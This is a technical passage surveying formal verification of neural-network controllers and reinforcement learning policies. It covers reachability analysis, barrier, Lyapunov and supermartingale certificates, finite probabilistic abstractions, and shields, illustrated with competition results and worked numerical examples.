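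A verifier can record a contradiction like this as a list of numbers for how much of each constraint to add or subtract. The checker then only has to do the arithmetic, using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and confirm that the cases together cover every input. Several research groups are working on proofs of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring competitors to provide them.

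This would make the results more trustworthy, but it would not help verification scale. The proof needs a contradiction for every case, so if the verifier needed a billion cases, the checker has to examine a billion contradictions. Constructing the proof by hand does not help either. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2025), Matthew Daggitt, who helped develop the competition's specification format, calls it infeasible to prove a network's properties directly in a proof assistant. Networks are too large, and they have no individually meaningful parts that a person could reason about one at a time. A proof assistant is more useful for checking the certificate or for connecting a network's property to a claim about the system around it.

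Even a checked proof may not account for rounding in the program that runs the network. PyRAT widens its bounds to cover rounding errors, but its developers state this guarantee only for ordinary processors, not for the GPUs that make large networks manageable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as software, with specifications that concern the rounded arithmetic the computer performs. It provides 912 verification problems written in C, from single activation functions to complete networks, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. The largest networks have 170,000 parameters; VGG-16 has more than 800 times as many.

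## Proofs for neural controllers in closed loop

The verifiers in the last section check properties of a single run of a network. In a closed loop, a controller runs repeatedly, and researchers have two main ways to prove properties of the whole sequence of actions. They can calculate, step by step, every state the system might reach, or they can find a function whose values show that the system never becomes unsafe. Both methods work today on small systems with simple controllers.

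### Enclosing every possible run

The reachable set of a system is all the states it can reach from given starting states. Its shape is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so reachability analysis computes an enclosure, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. If it does, the verifier cannot conclude anything yet, because the system may never reach that part of the enclosure.

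A standard example is a car with adaptive cruise control. Ten times a second, a neural controller reads the car's speed and its distance from the car in front and chooses an acceleration. The verifier starts with a range of possible positions and speeds for both cars. Bound propagation gives limits on the acceleration the network could choose anywhere in that range. The verifier then uses the equations of motion to enclose all the positions and speeds the cars could have at every moment of the next tenth of a second. It checks that the gap is always at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, then repeats the process with the enclosure as the new range.

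In the standard test, the car in front brakes suddenly and the verifier follows both cars for five seconds, or 50 rounds. Four tools proved this specification in 2026, each in under four seconds.

### How errors build up

Each round starts from the previous enclosure, so any excess width carries over. In a system with one state variable x, where the controller outputs u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

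A verifier that uses simple intervals bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds this to the range of x to get −1.5 to 1.5. This calculation does not account for u being negative whenever x is positive. Every further step multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the enclosure runs from about −58 to 58. It still contains the true range but is about 59,000 times as wide.

Better verifiers track how the quantities are related. They might write x as ε, a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1, and u as −ε/2. The sum is then ε/2, which is exact. Sets described this way, with several symbols that the state variables share, are called zonotopes. CORA, which also competes in VNN-COMP, uses a version that also allows products of symbols, so it can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state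 plus an interval for the error.

Some error always remains, because a neural network is not exactly linear or polynomial. Suppose the verifier knows only that u is within 0.01 of −x/2. If the enclosure extends a distance r on either side of zero, at the next step it extends r/2 + 0.01. Over time this distance settles at 0.02, because the controller shrinks the errors from earlier steps. In many systems, errors shrink less. If each step makes the enclosure 1% too wide and nothing shrinks the excess, it will be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and 145 times too wide after 500.

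### What the tools can prove

The best public record of closed-loop verification is a category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that doesn't rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The tools solved essentially the same set of problems as the year before. The most notable improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

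The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues call them fairly simple. In at least six benchmarks, the controller learned by imitating a conventional one. Only two benchmarks, spacecraft docking and robot navigation, clearly use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and the tools had trouble with both. Two cases are too few to show that such controllers are harder to verify in general, but the competition is only weak evidence that they are easy to verify.

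The table shows some of the results. "Partial" means that the proof covers only a smaller set of starting states, and "none" includes cases where a team reported no result.

| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle (simple car model) | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
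| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | None | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | None |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Partial |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None | None | Partial |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Partial | None | None |

These results depend on more than the number of state variables. The cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds. CORA proved the specification only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

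In the docking problem, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another spacecraft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit's nonlinear formula. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. The limit is about 0.403 metres per second at the corner nearest the other spacecraft, where the approaching spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

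Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, comes from the same family of collision-avoidance systems as ACAS Xu but advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advisories with any of three accelerations, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing the choice in advance. When the pilot always picked the worst acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft met the requirement at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5.

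At least one of these violations was unavoidable, whatever the networks advised. An aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second would be less than 98 feet above the intruder after two seconds, even with the strongest climb the benchmark allows. The two aircraft would still be 23 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so breaking the 100-foot rule at that point is not a near-collision. The specification may need changing more than the controller does, as with some of the rules that Reluplex checked.

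The ARCH-COMP specifications are also simple compared with what people may want from a robot. Most only require the system to reach one region or avoid another within a fixed time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time, and gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

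### The quadrotor and the cost of splitting

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is the largest system in the competition that any tool has verified. Its 12 state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rates of rotation. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The positions and velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. Within a five-second horizon, the drone must reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there.

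CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set first, because its enclosures are tighter for smaller starting sets. It cut each of the three position ranges into eight pieces and one velocity range into two, and took 3,466 seconds to verify all 1,024 resulting boxes. JuliaReach could not prove the original specification. Its partial proof covers starting ranges a hundredth as wide, which with six uncertain variables is a trillionth of the original volume.

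Splitting becomes impractical very quickly as the number of uncertain variables grows. Splitting each of the six uncertain variables into eight pieces would make 262,144 boxes, which would take about ten days to compute at CROWN-Reach's average speed. If all 12 variables started out uncertain and needed eight pieces each, there would be 8¹² (about 69 billion) boxes, and the computation would take more than 7,000 years.

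CORA's result shows that a good description of the set can greatly reduce how much splitting is needed. But no tool is best on every problem, since CORA failed on the double pendulum that CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. Nothing yet suggests that better descriptions alone will be enough for a system like a power grid, which can have thousands of state variables.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

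The navigation benchmark tests whether training can help. A robot must go around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Its two controllers were both trained with reinforcement learning and have the same structure, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller was trained on individual states. The robust one was trained on sets of states that represent uncertainty about the robot's state, and its weights were adjusted according to the network's response to each whole set.

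CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

This is better evidence for designing systems to be verifiable than the image classifiers were, because both controllers meet the same specification. But it comes from only one task, with four state variables. The results also don't show whether the robust controller is worse in some other way in exchange for being verifiable, such as taking a longer route or using more energy.

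A proof of this kind covers only a fixed length of time. The competition's longest horizon is 40 seconds, and the quadrotor's proof covers only the first five seconds of flight. A verifier can extend the proof indefinitely if the enclosure at some later time lies entirely inside the starting set, and the controller and equations of motion do not change, because the same argument then applies again from that time.

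### Proofs without a time limit

A neural certificate bases the whole proof on this kind of repetition. It is a learned function whose properties, once checked, imply that a controlled system is safe or stable. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, so enclosure errors do not build up over time. The required properties depend on what the certificate has to prove.

A barrier function B proves that a system never becomes unsafe. If x′ is the state that follows x under the controller, the conditions are:

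- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, which contains no unsafe state. In the toy system with an error of up to 0.01, suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe below −2 or above 2. Then B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because whenever |x| is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.51 from zero. This proves that the system is safe at every future step, whereas the interval method produced a useless enclosure within ten steps.

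A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles down at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. If the target is x = 0, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(x′) < V(x) for every state except the target

V is like the energy of a pendulum that friction gradually brings to rest. In the toy system without errors, V(x) = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step. For a real system, the second condition usually holds only in some region around the target, so the verifier looks for a number c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside that region. Any run that starts among those states stays there and approaches the target.

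Disturbances such as wind complicate this, because they can push the system away from the target. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a known limit, but only outside a small ball around the target. The system then ends up near the target instead of exactly on it. In the toy system with errors, for example, V is certain to decrease only when x is more than 0.02 from zero.

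A third type of certificate, a supermartingale, limits the probability of failure in a system with random events. To prove that the probability is at most p, the function V has to satisfy:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state
- V(x) ≥ 1/p for every unsafe state
- the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) for every state that is not unsafe

Suppose a boat is ten metres from a rock. Every second it drifts one metre closer with probability 1/3 or one metre further away with probability 2/3. Let V be 2ᵏ, where k is how many metres closer the boat is than at the start. The expected value of V a second later is 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V. V is 1 at the start and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at the rock, so the probability that the boat ever hits the rock is at most 1 in 1,024. Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of numerical limit on harm for guaranteed safe AI.

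### Learning a certificate and repairing it

Finding a suitable function for a complicated system is hard. Wei and colleagues note that how to construct Lyapunov functions automatically for nonlinear systems in general is still an open question. Researchers therefore train a neural network to be the certificate, often together with the controller.

Wei and colleagues start from a conventional controller design and sample many states. Training penalises the certificate V wherever it is not positive or does not decrease enough. The positivity penalty is max(ε − V(x), 0), where ε is a small safety margin. Another penalty encourages V to be large at the edge of the state space, which allows a larger certified region.

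Training covers only the sampled states, so a verifier must check the conditions over the whole region, typically by branch and bound. If it finds a state that violates a condition, researchers can add that state to the training data, retrain the network and check again. The certificate becomes a proof once the verifier shows that no state in the region violates a condition.

This loop may never finish. A failure does not show that the controller is unsafe, because a different function might have worked. It may also be hard to repair V in one part of the state space without breaking it in another, since the same weights determine V everywhere.

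Building some of the conditions into the network makes the check easier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that guarantee V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The method can then certify a larger region without retraining. Wei and colleagues instead restrict how quickly the network's output can change. This limits the curvature of V, which tightens the bounds in each box. However, a network with this restriction can represent fewer functions.

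Verifiers are improving too. The α,β-CROWN team reports in Kaulen et al. that a new method of discarding settled parts of a problem more than halved the time needed to check neural Lyapunov functions.

### How large the certified systems are

VNN-COMP has two benchmarks based on certificates. The first, cersyve, combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network that an ordinary verifier can check. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables. The specification covers the entire bounded state space, unlike the specifications in the image benchmarks.

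Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all 12 cersyve instances in 2026, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. The benchmark pairs a pre-trained certificate with a fine-tuned version for each task, so the equal numbers may mean that fine-tuning repaired the faulty certificates. SuperSimple, the entry without branch and bound, found all six counterexamples but proved no certificates. Proving certificates seems to require the splitting used in branch and bound, so the number of state variables is a serious limit here as well.

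The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. The network has 275 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as one ACAS Xu network. In each of the benchmark's 80 instances, the verifier must prove the stability conditions on a ring of states where V lies between two values. Enough of these rings can cover the region around the target.

Recent papers also deal with small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. Wei and colleagues studied systems with up to eight. Their certified region covered 86.88% of the state space for a system with two variables but only 0.85% for the one with eight.

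That drop is less serious than it looks, because even a good region can fill a small share of the volume in high dimensions. A ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional cube fills only about 1.6% of it, compared with 79% for a circle in a square. But the proof is of little use if the controller often starts outside its certified region, and Wei and colleagues call verification in high dimensions an open challenge. The work on structured Lyapunov functions also leaves larger systems for the future.

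Systems made of many similar parts may be an exception. In a line of self-driving cars, engineers want "string stability", meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. If each car's spacing error is provably at most 90% of the error of the car in front, the error shrinks down a line of any length. A verifier then has to analyse only one car and its neighbour. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies neural certificates to this property.

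A power grid also has many similar parts, such as batteries and heat pumps, but they affect one another through a shared network instead of in a simple line. VNN-COMP has a power-grid benchmark with up to 402 inputs. A neural network predicts how to run the grid for a given demand, and the verifier checks whether the prediction breaks physical or safety limits by more than a set tolerance. This covers only a single decision, and proving that a controller keeps the grid stable over time would be much harder.

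### What the proofs take for granted

A certificate removes the time limit, but like reachability analysis, it still needs a world model with accurate dynamics. If the model gives the wrong next state, V may increase in the real system where the verifier proved that it decreases.

Some of the models are approximations. In LSNC-ReLU, a small neural network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion because the real equations contain trigonometric functions that many verifiers handle poorly. The proof therefore covers the approximation. To apply it to the original equations, someone would have to prove a limit on the approximation's error and show that the certificate still works with an error of that size. The method of Wei and colleagues could treat such an error as a disturbance, but certificates that must allow for larger disturbances are harder to find and verify.

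Timing assumptions can change the result too. The fourth ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, while the other three model it as acting at fixed intervals and holding each action until the next. For a single pendulum, the other three proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found a run that violates it. Both results are correct for their own model, so an engineer would need to know which model describes the real device.

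The controllers in ARCH-COMP also receive exact measurements, such as positions and speeds. Many robots have to estimate these from camera images, and nobody has a complete mathematical model of what a camera might record. One VNN-COMP benchmark addresses this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A second neural network generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not apply if the real camera records a puddle or a parked vehicle that those two numbers cannot represent.

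## Finite abstractions of reinforcement learning agents

Most of the proofs in the last section give a yes-or-no answer about a controller that always takes the same action in the same state. But many policies trained by reinforcement learning choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and many environments are random too. For these systems it makes more sense to ask how likely a failure is. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a model with a finite number of states reaches a failure state within a given number of steps. A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so researchers first have to build a finite abstraction of the agent and its environment.

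### Building the finite model

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) shows how to build a finite abstraction of an agent with a neural policy by dividing the possible states into cells. One cell might contain every state in which a car is 10 to 12 metres behind another and closing at 1 to 2 metres per second.

For each cell, they work out how likely the policy is to choose each action. The network gives every action j a score zⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

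pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest value each score can reach in the cell. Suppose there are two actions, and the riskier one scores at most −1.9 throughout the cell while the other scores at least 2. Then the policy picks the riskier action with probability at most 1/(1 + e^3.9), just under 2%, in every state in the cell.

The equations of motion determine where each action can lead from the cell. Together with the action probabilities, they bound the probability of moving from one cell to another. These bounds define a finite model called an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A model checker then finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow.

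As an invented example, suppose a warehouse robot has three cells: "safe", "risky" and "failed". From "safe", it enters "risky" with a probability of at most 0.02 per step and otherwise stays where it is. From "risky", it fails with a probability of at most 0.1 and otherwise returns to "safe". Let bₖ(c) be the bound on the probability of failing within k steps from cell c. It is always 1 for "failed", and b₀ is 0 for the other two cells. After that,

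bₖ(c) = the maximum of Σ p(c′) bₖ₋₁(c′),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells c′ and the maximum is over all the transition probabilities p that the model allows.

With one step left, the bound is 0 from "safe" and 0.1 from "risky". With two steps left, a robot in "safe" can fail only by entering "risky" and then failing, so the bound is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. With three steps left, it may enter "risky" immediately or stay in "safe" with two steps left, so the bound is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00396, or 0.396%.

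The bound keeps rising and reaches about 86% after 1,000 steps. If the real probabilities were half their limits, the true figure would be about 39%. Both numbers would be unacceptable for a warehouse, but the example shows how far a correct bound can be from the real risk.

### Why the bound holds for the real robot

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the bound is correct provided that the verifier counts a cell as failed when any state in it is a failure. Now suppose the bounds are correct for k − 1 steps, and the robot is in state s with k steps left. The policy picks each action with a probability inside the range calculated for the cell, because the range covers every state in the cell. The action then takes the robot to a state inside one of the predicted cells, from which the probability of failure is at most that cell's bₖ₋₁. The real probability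 of failure from s is therefore at most a sum of the form above, and the model checker takes the largest such sum as bₖ.

Bacci and Parker prove this in general. Their theorem requires only that the ranges cover everything the policy might choose and the predicted cells cover everywhere the actions might lead. Large cells can make the bound too high, but never too low. The equations of motion have to be right, as with the proofs in the last section.

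### How the number of cells grows

If the verifier divides each state variable into ten ranges, a system with four variables has 10⁴ cells and a system with 12, such as the quadrotor in the last section, has 10¹². At a millisecond per cell, the smaller system would take ten seconds and the larger one about 32 years.

Practical tools do better than a uniform grid. Bacci and Parker create only the cells that the agent might reach, and they split a cell only where the policy's action probabilities vary too much within it. To choose the split, they run the network on 1,000 random states from the cell and look for the boundary that best separates states where an action is likely from those where it is not. They also compared different cell shapes, because a rectangle often fits the policy's behaviour poorly. In some runs, they saved time by merging new cells into earlier ones that contained them,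 which can loosen the bound.

The table shows some of the results. The ball must never stop bouncing, the car must not overtake the car in front, and the pendulum must stay in a range from which the controller can still bring it upright.

| Environment | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | Cells | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 2 | 2 of 32 units | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 0% | 1 min |
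| Bouncing ball, more starting states | 2 | 2 of 32 units | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, more starting states | 2 | 2 of 32 units | 20 | Rectangles | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, more starting states | 2 | 2 of 32 units | 20 | Octagons, merged | 0% | 33 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 7 | Rectangles, coarse, merged | 62% | 29 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 7 | Octagons, finer | 3.1% | 152 min |
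| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 of 64 units | 6 | Rectangles | 5.7% | 69 min |

All of these bounds are proven, but the ball results show that a high bound is weak evidence of an unsafe policy. Bacci and Parker used octagons to prove that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the 63% bound came entirely from the abstraction. The bound was that loose only when they combined rectangles with merging, since rectangles without merging gave 0.6% and octagons with merging gave 0%. The true risk for the cars and the pendulum may also be far below the bounds in the table.

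These very short horizons are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, most of which went into building the model. In the last section, four tools verified another cruise controller, a deterministic one, for 50 steps in under four seconds each. A random policy with two actions can produce 128 action sequences in seven steps and about 10¹⁵ in 50, so the verifier has to merge many of them, which loosens the bound.

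The earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) verified deterministic policies on unreliable equipment, which carries out an action twice by mistake with probability 0.2. The policy networks had three hidden layers of 64 units. A pendulum with two state variables needed up to about 225,000 cells and 50 minutes, and a cart-pole with four needed about 75,000 cells and half an hour. Bacci and Parker proved that the probability of failure was zero for some of the pendulum's starting states and low for much of the cart-pole's. These proofs cover only seven steps, whereas the cart-pole benchmark in ARCH-COMP covers 500.

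### Running the network in every state

Some environments, such as a game on a grid, are already finite and don't need to be divided into cells. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for these. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the network to see which action it picks, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats until no new states appear. Storm, an existing model checker, then computes the probability of failure in the resulting model. This is again a proof about the model, but it gives the probability itself instead of an upper bound.

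COOL-MC never analyses the inside of the network, so it works with any architecture, and the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. Bak and Tran's collision search had the same advantage. The number of states is a much tighter limit. In one test, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid has to avoid two obstacles. The agent and each obstacle can be on any of the 100 squares, so there are 100³, or a million, states. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build this model on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, and Storm took under four minutes to check it. The check also worked on an 11 × 11 grid, which has 1.77 million states, but failed on a 12 × 12 grid, which has about 3 million.

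A larger computer could handle the 12 × 12 grid, but a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by more than a hundred, and so would a fourth.

Fixing the policy makes the model smaller. The full 10 × 10 model, which included every action the agent might take, had 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. When COOL-MC kept only the actions the network chose, 29 million transitions remained. In a very small model of an electricity grid, the policy reached only 40 of 271 states, and COOL-MC took less than a second to calculate a 2% probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps. The designers of a gatekeeper for a real grid would want this kind of number, but a real grid has vastly more states.

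Later work applies the same idea to other policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers networks that choose actions at random, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) studies policies for treating sepsis in intensive care. The sepsis model is small enough for a model checker to calculate the best survival probability that any policy could achieve. COOL-MC can then calculate how a particular network compares with that best result and which information about the patient the network depends on. One feature was the most important in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced the survival probability more than removing any other. This might help a doctor decide whether to trust the network's advice, though the survival probabilities are only as good as the model of how patients respond to treatment.

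### Splitting cells only when a proof fails

Another approach starts with large cells and splits them only when they prevent a proof. Suppose a robot moves along squares numbered 0 to 10, and square 10 is unsafe. It starts at 0. Its policy moves right from squares 0 to 4, left from 5 to 8, and right from 9. If one cell contains squares 0 to 9, the abstraction allows a failure, because the policy would step from 9 to 10. But the robot never gets to 9, since it turns back at 5. The counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the abstraction. If the verifier splits the cell between 5 and 6, every move from the lower cell stays inside it, which proves that the robot never reaches square 10.

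Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this process, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their program searches the abstraction for a path to an unsafe state, then checks whether the real system can follow it. If the system can follow it, the policy is unsafe. If it can't, because the environment does not allow a move or the policy would choose a different action, the program adds a dividing line that excludes the path and searches again. In a system with finitely many states, this always ends with either a proof of safety or a real path to an unsafe state, given enough time.

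An earlier version needed people to supply the dividing lines, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes as a significant burden. Performance depended heavily on how many they supplied. With too few lines, each question about the network covered a large region and was slow to answer, while too many lines created too many cells.

Vinzent and his colleagues tested 27 policies on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks without leaving too many on the table and sliding numbered tiles around a board. The program proved 14 of the policies safe, found real failures in six, and did not settle the other seven within 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found failures in the same six policies, sometimes much faster, but could not prove any policy safe.

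These proofs have no time limit, and they assume the worst about actions that might fail instead of assigning probabilities. The times for one version of the block puzzle, for networks with two hidden layers, show that both the environment and the network limit this method:

| Blocks | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
| 6 | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
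| 8 | 29,156 s | Not finished | Not finished |

With the smallest networks, two more blocks multiplied the time by about 30, and another two multiplied it by over 100. Network size matters here because the program has to account for everything the network might do within a cell. COOL-MC avoids this by running the network on one state at a time, but it must visit every state the policy can reach.

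*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) has since extended the method to probabilities. The extended method can determine whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen limit, and repeated runs with different limits give both an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound is a real improvement because a high upper bound alone, such as the 63% for the bouncing ball, could be due to either the policy or the abstraction. If the lower bound is also high, the policy is the cause.

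### Learning the model from experience

All the methods so far need someone to write down how the environment behaves. An agent can instead learn a simplified world model from experience, which a model checker can then analyse. The result is useful only if the learned model is close to reality. As in the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, errors add up over time. If the learned probability of any event at the next step is always within ε of the real one, the probability of failing within k steps is off by at most kε.

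The calculation is a proof, but ε has to be estimated from data. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that researchers can already learn models with measurable errors, including some for analysing neural policies. But he says current error estimates are cautious and often assume that the agent has explored the whole environment or will keep seeing the same kind of situations. At best, the final guarantee then holds with some statistical confidence.

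Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that learned its model mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never encountered one. The model's average error, measured in the corridor, might be tiny despite this danger. He proposes that the agent update its error estimate as it gathers data and treat routes it has rarely taken as uncertified. This would make the guarantee more accurate, but the robot would have to avoid unfamiliar places or accept some risk while exploring them.

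### Agents with memory and teams of agents

Many agents cannot observe everything relevant to their decisions. For example, a robot that cannot see behind a shelf needs to remember whether somebody just walked there. Recurrent networks store this information as a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the agent's next action depends on both the hidden state and the current observation.

A verifier then has to consider every hidden state that the agent's past could have produced. Bounding each hidden value separately is too imprecise, because most combinations within those bounds never occur in practice. Marzari and colleagues describe two older approaches. One converts the recurrent network into a finite model, whose size grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. The other computes reachable sets, which requires known dynamics.

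Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use statistics instead. They record hidden states during training and train a classifier to recognise which ones can occur in a given situation. Then they generate random hidden states, discard the ones the classifier rejects, and count how often the policy chooses a bad action in the rest.

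The experiments used robots that have to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, an exact method that used the same classifier found bad actions for 1.43% of the possible hidden states and took 216 seconds. The statistical method estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, with a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. Without the classifier, the estimate was almost 24%, because it included hidden states that never occur. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method did not finish within 45 minutes, while the statistical method estimated 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 percentage points.

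That margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero or more than 3%. More samples reduce the margin slowly. By the formula that Marzari and Marchesini use, 99% confidence with a sampling error of one percentage point requires about 26,500 hidden states, and reducing the error to 0.1 points requires 2.65 million. The classifier's mistakes add to the margin. The confidence level also assumes that training covered the histories the robot will have in use, so it would not account for the forklifts in Delgrange's example. The method counts bad choices among the hidden states that are possible in a situation, so its results are not the probability of a collision on an actual trip.

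Marzari and Marchesini also applied the method to two agents that must push a box together. They checked each agent separately and reported the worse result, which kept the calculation manageable. However, two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still cause an accident together. For example, two robots that each enter a narrow corridor whenever their own end looks clear may collide in the middle. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checks on individual agents are enough to show that a team is safe.

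The survey considers methods that check single decisions the most mature. Methods that check behaviour over many steps have no standard benchmarks, and their main obstacle is scalability. Transformers bring further problems because their layers don't divide into simple linear cases as ReLUs do, and because they take in histories of varying length. The only formal tool in the survey's comparison that covers transformers is not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies.

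The survey also describes methods that map where a policy makes bad decisions, which can show engineers where to retrain it. In a comparison on vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 106 minutes to find the whole unsafe region. PREMAP found about 91% of it in 13 seconds without wrongly including any safe states. A statistical method covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A partial map is often enough for retraining, but it can't guarantee safety, because the policy may also fail in the unmapped part.

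### Shields

When an agent is too complicated to verify, one option is to add a shield, which blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. The shield uses a table or set of rules that a program computes in advance from a model.

Suppose a robot uses one unit of battery each turn, whether it moves one square or waits, and can recharge only at its charger. A state is unsafe if the battery is empty anywhere else. To build the shield, a program first removes the unsafe states. It then removes every state from which all actions lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The first pass removes the state with one unit left two squares from the charger, because any action empties the battery before the robot gets there. The second pass removes the state with two units left three squares away, because every action leads to a state removed in the first. The remaining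 states are those in which the battery holds at least as many units as there are squares to the charger.

An action is safe if it always leads to another remaining state. If the robot has five units of battery and is four squares from the charger, the shield allows it to move closer, which would leave it with four units and three squares to go. The shield blocks a move away, which would leave it with four units and five squares to go. The program has removed every state that has no safe action, so the robot always has a permitted move.

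In a random environment, avoiding all risk may be impossible. The program then calculates, for each action, the lowest probability of failure the agent can achieve after taking it, and the shield blocks actions for which this probability is too high. In the warehouse example, suppose that a robot in "risky" can either continue, with a 10% chance of failing, or retreat, with a 1% chance. If it doesn't fail, either action returns it to "safe". A shield that forces the robot to retreat reduces the three-step bound from 0.396% to 0.0396%. The lower bound still relies on the earlier proof that the policy enters "risky" at most 2% of the time. If nobody has analysed the policy, the shield's designers must assume that it enters "risky" whenever it can, and the bound becomes 1%.

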